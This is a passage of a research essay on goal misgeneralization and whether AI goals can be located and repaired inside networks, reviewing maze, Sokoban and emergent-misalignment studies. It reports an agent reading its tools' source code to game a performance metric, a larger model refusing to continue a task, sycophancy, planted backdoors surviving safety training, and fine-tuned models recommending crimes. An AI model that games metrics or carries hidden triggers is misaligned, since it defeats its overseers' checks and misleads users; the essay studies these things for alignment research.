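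This exchange shows that the model understood the intended task, but it is weaker evidence about what the model would pursue. Soares had already argued that good answers to moral questions are little evidence about the danger. Chimpanzees are better than squirrels at learning from human cues, but that is no reason to expect a more intelligent chimpanzee to give up its hunger drive once it understood genetic fitness. Thorstad's argument about broad training doesn't rest on this exchange alone, though. A model that has practised many tasks with correct feedback has had more opportunities to lose a proxy goal than the key-collecting agent.

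### Is judging easier than achieving?

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge reverses Soares's claim, arguing that judging whether an outcome is good is usually easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one. For example, people can oppose making a plague without knowing how to make one. Language models also learn about human values from their training text, because people often discuss their values.

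Some of Millidge's evidence comes from language model training, where a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, is often just a small network or a single layer attached to a large model that already has the relevant knowledge. A system that is uncertain about an outcome can also assume it is bad and avoid it. There is no equally simple way to deal with uncertainty about how to achieve something.

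But the ability to judge outcomes is a capability too. The delivery robot might know which door the label refers to and still go to the red one. Millidge's argument makes it more plausible that a capable system will have the knowledge it needs to pursue the right target, but something must also make the system act on that knowledge.

Kumar's list includes the argument that capability requires a lot of knowledge, whereas alignment may need only a pointer to part of it. Kumar compares this to GPT-3, which cost millions of dollars to train but only thousands to fine-tune for summarizing text. If the robot's target is "whichever door the label refers to", and it identifies that door using its own understanding of labels, then learning to read smudged digits improves both its competence and the accuracy of its target. If the pointer leads to "the red door" instead, better vision just helps it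 find red doors. More knowledge can fill in a target that points to the right concept, but it won't necessarily redirect one that points elsewhere.

Millidge also concedes that a reward model can have adversarial failures, which are inputs it scores highly but people would reject. A policy may find these if it optimizes directly against the reward model without restraint, especially if the policy is much more powerful than the reward model. So even if judging is easier in ordinary cases, a strong planner like the one Ngo and colleagues describe may search for cases the reward model gets wrong, and a better planner may find errors that a weaker one would never have encountered.

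Steven Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise AI systems. If people review each step, they can explain what they want whenever a discovery creates new options. If systems generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them without people, they will repeatedly change their own situation. Experiments and consistency checks can keep improving their knowledge, but they don't test whether a goal is the one people wanted. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, partly because he doubts that people will stay involved in every step. Each side may therefore be right about different systems, and how independent a system's goals are from its capabilities may depend as much on how people use it as on how it works inside.

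### What larger models have shown

Measurements of language models show different trends. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden tests of the same specification. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between the two scores. They seemed better at inferring the design that the tests were meant to check, although even the strongest had a gap.

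This is some evidence that the target improves with competence, but weaker models may have failed the hidden tests because they couldn't build the program properly. In that case, part of the improvement was in capability alone. The remaining gap in the strongest models is harder to explain this way, though it doesn't prove that they were aiming only at the tests.

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tests agents under pressure to meet a performance target, and finds that scale had opposite effects in two model families. In both families, the larger model understood more about its situation. In one, it read the source code of its tools, found exploitable settings and used them to game the metric, while the smaller model ran the tools with default settings and accepted the result. In the other, the larger model was better at recognising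 ethical or legal problems, and refused to continue because of them.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, asks how much effort it takes to bring a particular fault below a fixed level as models grow. The framework assumes that

effort = a × N^α

where N is the model's size and a and α are constants for each kind of fault. If the budget for safety grows in proportion to size, the effort takes up a smaller share of it when α is below 1 and a larger share when α is above 1.

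Canale fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. For risky dispositions that the models stated when asked, α was 0.48, so a model 100 times larger would need about 9 times the effort. For false answers, α was −0.05, so the effort hardly changed with size. For sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, α was 0.89, but the uncertainty was too great to say whether scale helped. For the first two faults, α rose towards 1 among the larger models, so the overall trend may not continue.

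These figures measure how hard it is to correct a fault once researchers know what to train against. They don't show which target a model will learn if nobody corrects it. Still, they are evidence against the idea that a bad target always becomes harder to change as a model becomes more competent.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a more direct way to test whether a target improves. Developers would write many specific requirements, such as stopping fully at a stop sign and avoiding a rare hazard, and give each its own test situations and an acceptable level of error. The developers would then train a model on some requirements and test it on others. Finding that a more capable model did better on the requirements it had trained on but not on the new ones would be evidence of something like independence.

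Such a test could require a lot of data. With their simplest method, estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples of each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements. The guarantee also applies only if developers draw the requirements independently from a collection that represents what people want, and nobody has a general way to write such a collection.

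### When a system's reasoning changes its objective

So far the target has been something that training may or may not improve. Hubinger worried less about Barnett's lander than about a system whose objective changes in response to its own optimization. Such a system's goals and capabilities would be entangled, and there might be no fixed goal for the numerical example to hold constant.

Byrnes illustrates this with a story about a designer who creates humans 100,000 years ago and gives them drives such as hunger, curiosity and an aversion to pain. The designer tests them in Africa, where the drives lead them to eat well and have children, and then leaves. Returning today, the designer finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary worlds in video games, and taking drugs that suppress their hunger. The original drives still influence people, but they now lead people to want things they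 have invented, and some people have acted on some of their preferences to change others.

Entanglement could make a system less dangerous than one with a fixed goal if its objectives changed often and at random. Suppose a harmful project takes 50 steps, and at each step there is a 10% chance that the system permanently abandons it. The system would then finish the project with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Kumar's list includes a similar idea, that the usual reasons to seek power may not apply strongly to systems whose thinking doesn't divide neatly into goals and capabilities.

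But some harmful projects take only a few steps, and a 5-step project would still succeed 59% of the time. A change of objective also need not stop an AI system from gathering money or computing power, since these would be useful for the next objective too. And the changes may not be random. Byrnes thinks that human culture has tended to drift towards things that satisfy people's drives more directly, such as social media and addictive drugs. An AI system whose objective drifted steadily in one direction could remain dangerous throughout, even though the objective kept changing.

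A system that starts with the right goal could also lose it as its thinking changes. If each major change carried a 1% risk of replacing that goal with a wrong one, the chance that the system still had the right goal after 100 changes would be about 37%. Its developers might test it carefully at the beginning and still learn little about what it would want later. Byrnes makes this point about people. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can examine his own mind, but he is still very uncertain about what humanity will become.

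Entangled systems are therefore not safer in general. Frequent change makes them less dangerous by disrupting long plans, but a system can be thoroughly entangled without changing in that way. A system's objective could also improve as it reasons, for example if it kept revising its idea of what people want by asking them. In every case, though, entanglement makes it harder to infer later behaviour from earlier tests and to find something to repair.

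### What it takes to repair a goal

The numerical example used only the probability of success, the probability of having the right goal and the value of each outcome. An entangled system could have the same numbers as Ngo and colleagues' planner, so both could be equally dangerous, but the planner would be easier to repair. If its goal were wrong and its plans succeeded 95% of the time, replacing its reward model with a correct one would raise the expected value from −9.5 to +9.5, provided its ability to plan survived.

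If the replacement damaged the planner's skills and p fell to 0.1, the expected value would be only +1. That is an improvement, but the system would hardly work, and people might be tempted to go back to the old one. In a real task, a failed plan could also do harm. Editing a goal is therefore a good remedy only if the system is causally separable, at least for that edit.

Reading a goal from a network's activations requires less than changing the goal without harming the skills. As with any probe, though, the state that researchers read must help determine what the system does. To repair the goal using that reading, they would also need to know that changing the state redirects the robot and leaves it able to find its way. If the system's goals and capabilities are entangled, even an accurate reading could soon be out of date, and the system's later reasoning might undo an edit that worked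 at first.

Partial control may be easier to achieve. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarizing Owain Evans's work, describes "persona vectors", which researchers find by comparing a model's internal activity in examples with and without a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can use these vectors to increase or reduce the trait, although the vectors don't explain the model's full concept of it. Reducing sycophancy could make a model more honest about its work without changing which task it is trying to complete.

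Canale cites research that gives another example of partial separation. Removing about 3% of a model's parameters compromised its safety without much effect on its usefulness. This helps an attacker, who can remove some of what makes the model behave safely and keep most of its other skills. The finding doesn't show that a similarly small change could replace a wrong goal with the right one.

Other remedies don't require anyone to find a goal inside the network. People can supervise a system, limit what it can do or switch it off. They can also retrain it on situations where it goes wrong, if they know what those situations are. Canale planted a backdoor in the Qwen2.5 models, so that a particular trigger in the input would produce unwanted behaviour. Training on 128 to 256 examples that included the trigger was enough to remove the behaviour, but in four of the five model sizes the backdoor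 survived safety training that did not include the trigger.

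## What has been found inside networks that pursue unintended goals?

Before researchers can correct a wrong goal inside a network, they have to find what determines the network's target. Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the published examples conclusively showed only behavioural misgeneralization. By then a few researchers had begun to look inside the game-playing agents, and others have since examined agents that plan and language models that navigate grids or give harmful advice.

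### The actor and the critic in CoinRun

The agent that ran past the coin has two outputs: an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates value, the reward still to come. The training algorithm uses the critic's estimates to judge which of the actor's choices to reinforce. After training, only the actor affects what the agent does.

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin in view and some without. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They also traced how sensitive the estimates were to different parts of an image, and found them at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

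They then made the end wall passable. An actor with the critic's target would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, even though the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though both learned from the same rewards in the same training run.

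Ordinary levels could not have shown whether the agent was running right or running to the wall, so making the wall passable gave new evidence about its behavioural target. A researcher looking for a stored goal might well have mistaken the critic for one, because it scores situations. But replacing the critic after training would not have redirected the agent, whereas replacing the reward model of a planner like PlaNet should redirect the planner. The experiment therefore supports behavioural separability, and it gives an example of a value estimate that is easy to read but does not control behaviour once training ends. If training continued, the critic would affect the agent again. Langosco and colleagues point out that a mismatch between the critic and the agent's behaviour could cause goal misgeneralization even when the critic has learned the true value.

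### The cheese channels in a maze network

Alex Turner objected to the idea that training picks a goal at random, using evidence from a network that controls a mouse in a maze. He supervised the study of that network, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). Langosco and colleagues had trained the network, which has 3.5 million parameters, in mazes where the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top right.

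The researchers first looked for a pattern in these choices by running the mouse through about 5,000 mazes that had a "decision square", where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. Always guessing that the mouse would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when this distance was short, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. The researchers concluded that the network pursues several goals and that the context affects which one it pursues.

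About halfway through the network, its activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By inspection, the researchers found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. To test whether the network uses these channels, they replaced their activations with those from other mazes. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly through the position of the cheese, though they seem to carry a little other information.

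Next they tried to steer the mouse by raising a single activation, out of 32,768, in one of the cheese channels. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze corresponding to that activation. To measure this effect, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated how likely the mouse was to walk straight there. They averaged this probability over the steps of the path so that long and short paths would be comparable.

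In mazes of 13 × 13 squares the average score was 0.647 for the edit to one channel and 0.695 for edits to all eleven. These figures sound better than they are, because they apply to each step. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete the path without a wrong move only 1.3% of the time. At 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. (A mouse that takes a wrong turn can still come back, so it would arrive more often than that.)

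The edits worked less well in larger mazes, and worst for squares far from the route to the top-right corner. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found.

They also tried a broader edit using what they called the cheese vector, which is the network's activations in a maze with cheese minus its activations in the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top-right corner attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

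Mini and colleagues describe the network as containing "redundant, distributed, and retargetable goal representations". The evidence that the representations are redundant and retargetable is good, at least in part of the maze, but I would hesitate to call them goal representations.

The channels record where the cheese is, so moving a peak of activation is much like showing the network the cheese somewhere else. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. A mouse that was still as interested in cheese but had a false map would behave the same way, and so would the delivery robot if someone swapped the two doors in its input. The corner vector may work similarly, because the researchers made it by comparing a maze with a version whose reachable corner was higher up.

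An edit would clearly change the mouse's goal if it made the mouse treat some other object as it now treats cheese, wherever that object was. The study supports a weaker kind of causal separability, in which the network can use its way-finding to steer the mouse toward a location that someone has set by hand. Even this separability is only partial, and the path score can't show why an edit failed, because it falls whether the mouse heads somewhere else or gets lost.

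### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The agents in the next two studies solve these puzzles as their designers intended, so neither study shows goal misgeneralization. The studies are relevant because Ngo and colleagues left open how far model-free networks learn to plan towards outcomes.

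In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent on 8 × 8 boards with four boxes. They then trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe used only the 32 activations for its own square in one layer, yet the probes did far better than ones given the raw board. The predicted moves usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a level, the predicted routes became more accurate, which suggests that the agent used the time to improve its plan.

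To test whether the agent acts on these plans, the researchers altered them. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for walking to the boxes, and another 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one of the boxes. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers used the directions that the probes had learned to add "never" to squares on the short route in the agent's plan, and an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with untrained, random probes.

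| Layer edited | Walking route, trained probe | Walking route, random probe | Pushing route, trained probe | Pushing route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results varied widely among the random probes, but the trained probes did much better on average. This is better evidence of causal separability than the maze edits, because an edit counted only if the agent finished the puzzle, which required it to keep its competence. However, the edits changed only the route. The boxes still ended up on the targets, so the experiment separates a plan from the skill of carrying it out without changing the goal.

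In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a similar agent and found that they could read most of its plan from single channels, without a probe. They identified 59 "path channels", in which a high activation on a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. Wiping what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Wiping the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, while wiping a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels wiped doesn't fully explain the difference.

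Taufeeque and colleagues also compared how often edits to the channels and edits based on probes made the agent take a different action. For box movements, channel edits succeeded 86.3% of the time and probe edits 82.5%. For the agent's own movements, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The study also explains how the agent makes a plan. The network first marks squares next to the boxes and targets. Learned weights then extend these marks a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it. If two routes compete, the one with the stronger activations suppresses the other. The researchers used this understanding to get an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve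 a 40 × 40 level, by multiplying the extending weights by 1.4.

They conclude that mesa-optimizers exist, at least in this small form. The evidence for internal search is strong. It is harder to tell whether the agent has an explicitly represented objective, as Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires, and the answer seems to differ for two things the agent pursues. The agent has channels that mark the target squares. It also prefers short routes, because training deducted 0.1 reward for every step, but its path channels do not record how long a route is. It takes the shorter route mainly because a shorter path joins up sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

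So the preference for short routes is built into the way the agent searches. Editing a stored value could not replace it, and changing how fast paths grow would also change the agent's planning. Editing the channels for target squares might send boxes elsewhere, but it would raise the same doubt as the cheese edits, because those channels are also part of the agent's map. Even in one of the best understood planning networks, goals and capabilities are only partly separate.

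### Reading a language model's map

The study of GPT-OSS-20B in grid mazes, discussed in the first section, also decoded a map, a plan and a distance. Arghal and colleagues collected the model's activations before and after it wrote out its reasoning. From the activations before reasoning, a small non-linear probe correctly identified about 70% of the squares as wall, open space, goal or agent. It was most accurate on 11 × 11 grids, at 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Even on 15 × 15 grids, its best guess for the goal was less than two squares off on average. After reasoning, the map's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

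The distance to the goal was also readable, with an average error of 3.16 steps before reasoning and 2.67 after. To look for a plan, the researchers trained a decoder to give the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't work out later moves from its own earlier guesses. The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before reasoning. Random guessing would get all five right about 0.1% of the time, but a decoder could beat that just by learning that moves often continue in the same direction.

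To help distinguish a wrong goal from a mistake about the world, one analysis compared the model's moves with the best moves on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% of its moves were best on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one, so the model may have been heading for the correct goal with an inaccurate idea of where things were. However, slightly more of its moves overall, about 87%, were best on the real grid. A map that puts the goal a square or two away from its true position will also make some bad moves look sensible by chance.

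Most of the study reads the model's activations without changing them. The exception is the patching tests from the first section, which used 7 × 7 grids. Patching a single layer left the model's move unchanged in all 456 runs. It also left the move unchanged in 144 control runs, where the altered grid had the same best move as the original. Patching every layer did redirect the model, but at the positions that describe the grid, this replaces nearly everything the model has computed there, which is close to giving it a different grid. The study therefore supports the claim that the model represents where its goal is, but it doesn't isolate a state that makes that square the goal. The prompt set the goal, which was the intended one.

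### Predicting a target from training history

Researchers can study where an agent's target comes from without examining the network's internals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. The researchers trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward. They tested each agent in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object it reached first, if any, across 100 episodes.

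The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even between objects that no training stage had used as a goal. Training had not rewarded this consistency. For each agent, the researchers scored every object using three quarters of the pairs. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often.

Brown and Young then tried to predict the choices from the training history alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their sum reaches a fixed value, and more noticeable features get a larger share of the increase.

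As a simplified example, suppose all features are equally noticeable and start at 0, and training stops when the goal object has a value of 2.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

In the second row, the red cross already has a value of 1 when the second stage begins, because it is red. Training only has to add 1 more, which it divides between red and cross. If this agent later meets a blue diamond and a blue cross, it will prefer the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded crosses.

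The real agents behaved much like this. One that trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses far less than an agent that trained only on the red cross. Another, trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross, still sought out blue objects and diamonds. Further training with correct feedback had added a target without removing the old one, presumably because nothing in the second stage discouraged pursuing the old one.

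The full model uses ten changing values and 57 constants shared by all 298 agents. It predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of cases, compared with 77.28% for a version given only the last stage of training. When the researchers excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79.03% and 71.69%. These results are for the data used to fit the model, but its error was hardly any larger on held-out training histories. The order of the stages made little difference, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous scored 87.10%.

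This is strong evidence for separability across models, because the agents shared an architecture and a training method but learned different targets. It is less clear that they were equally competent, because agents ignored many objects, and an episode that ends at neither object could reflect a lack of interest or a lack of skill. The study provides no evidence about representational separability, because the ten values are part of the researchers' model of the agents, and nobody has looked for counterparts among each network's 4.8 million parameters. It also used only one kind of network, one kind of maze and a single random seed for each training history.

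### Directions linked to broad misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly. After fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code, a model may praise dictators or recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It has let them test whether something inside a model controls a broad disposition, though it isn't goal misgeneralization in the strict sense, since the training examples are themselves bad.

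*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the most detailed of these tests. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. These differences lay mostly along a few directions, which were similar across four unrelated topics.

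Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's activations throughout a harmful fine-tune. The model gave misaligned answers 0.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% without the removal, and removing random directions made no difference. Adding the directions to a model with no harmful fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are good evidence that the directions causally affect the disposition.

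It is less certain exactly what these directions change. Some of it may be style, since they overlapped by about 18% with directions that Nadaf had extracted for style. Removing them seems to have left general competence intact, because the coherence of the answers rose from 85.9 to 96.3 out of 100. But it also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was meant to teach, which was giving bad advice on one subject.

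A stronger push in the harmful direction does damage competence. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that, of several strengths tested on Qwen3.5-27B, a moderate one caused the most misalignment. The average coherence score fell from 94.05 at a strength of 1 to 4.30 at a strength of 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent enough to count. Misalignment appeared to fall at the highest strength only because the model had stopped producing meaningful text.

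Artificial tasks give clearer evidence. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) built two synthetic worlds in which every answer had an aligned and a misaligned version. In both, moving activations along one direction could cause misalignment and partly reverse it, though reversing it was harder. In the first world, harmful fine-tuning replaced aligned answers with misaligned ones and produced almost no answers that matched neither version. In the second, it also disrupted some answers to one of the tasks.

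Repairing a misaligned model along a single direction has had limited success. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7%, and then steered it with an honesty direction from the original model. One steering method raised its honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% but left 24.2% of its answers misaligned. Another raised the score to 74.6% and left 20.8% misaligned. Both honesty scores were well above the original model's 56.3%. If the misaligned disposition were just a lack of honesty, a model more honest than the original should not have stayed so misaligned.

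Even when an edit works well, it is doubtful that what it changes is a goal. In Nadaf's tests, a judge model rated single answers to questions. A model that gives reckless answers on many subjects has a changed character, or is playing a different one, but it is not necessarily pursuing any outcome. To show that an edit changed a model's goal, researchers would have to give the model a long task with obstacles and find that the edit changed what it kept working towards but not its skill.

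### Why a working edit may not have found the goal

An edit can succeed by reaching just one of several places that influence a behaviour. The cheese channels are an example, and the misalignment directions may be another. Nadaf tried three ways of editing a model's weights after fine-tuning to remove the disposition, and none removed it. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure that carried the disposition formed again inside the part Nadaf had cleared. Removing the same directions from the weight updates during training, rather than from the activations, also had no effect.

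Different fine-tunes may still rely on some of the same components. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, by how much they contributed to the misaligned direction. Three of the five highest-ranked locations were the same in every fine-tune. This suggests a common mechanism spread over several components, but it doesn't show whether those components also have other functions.

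*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence that emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign the models. A direction extracted from such models could therefore partly reflect superficial features such as length.

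Side effects are a separate problem. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) tested several ways of steering models and found that an edit could shift activations consistently in the intended direction and still fail under stress or reduce capability too much. How much capability the model lost seemed to depend on how far the edit overlapped with directions the model needs for other tasks. An edit can therefore redirect a model on the examples researchers used to develop the edit and still damage the model's skills in new situations.
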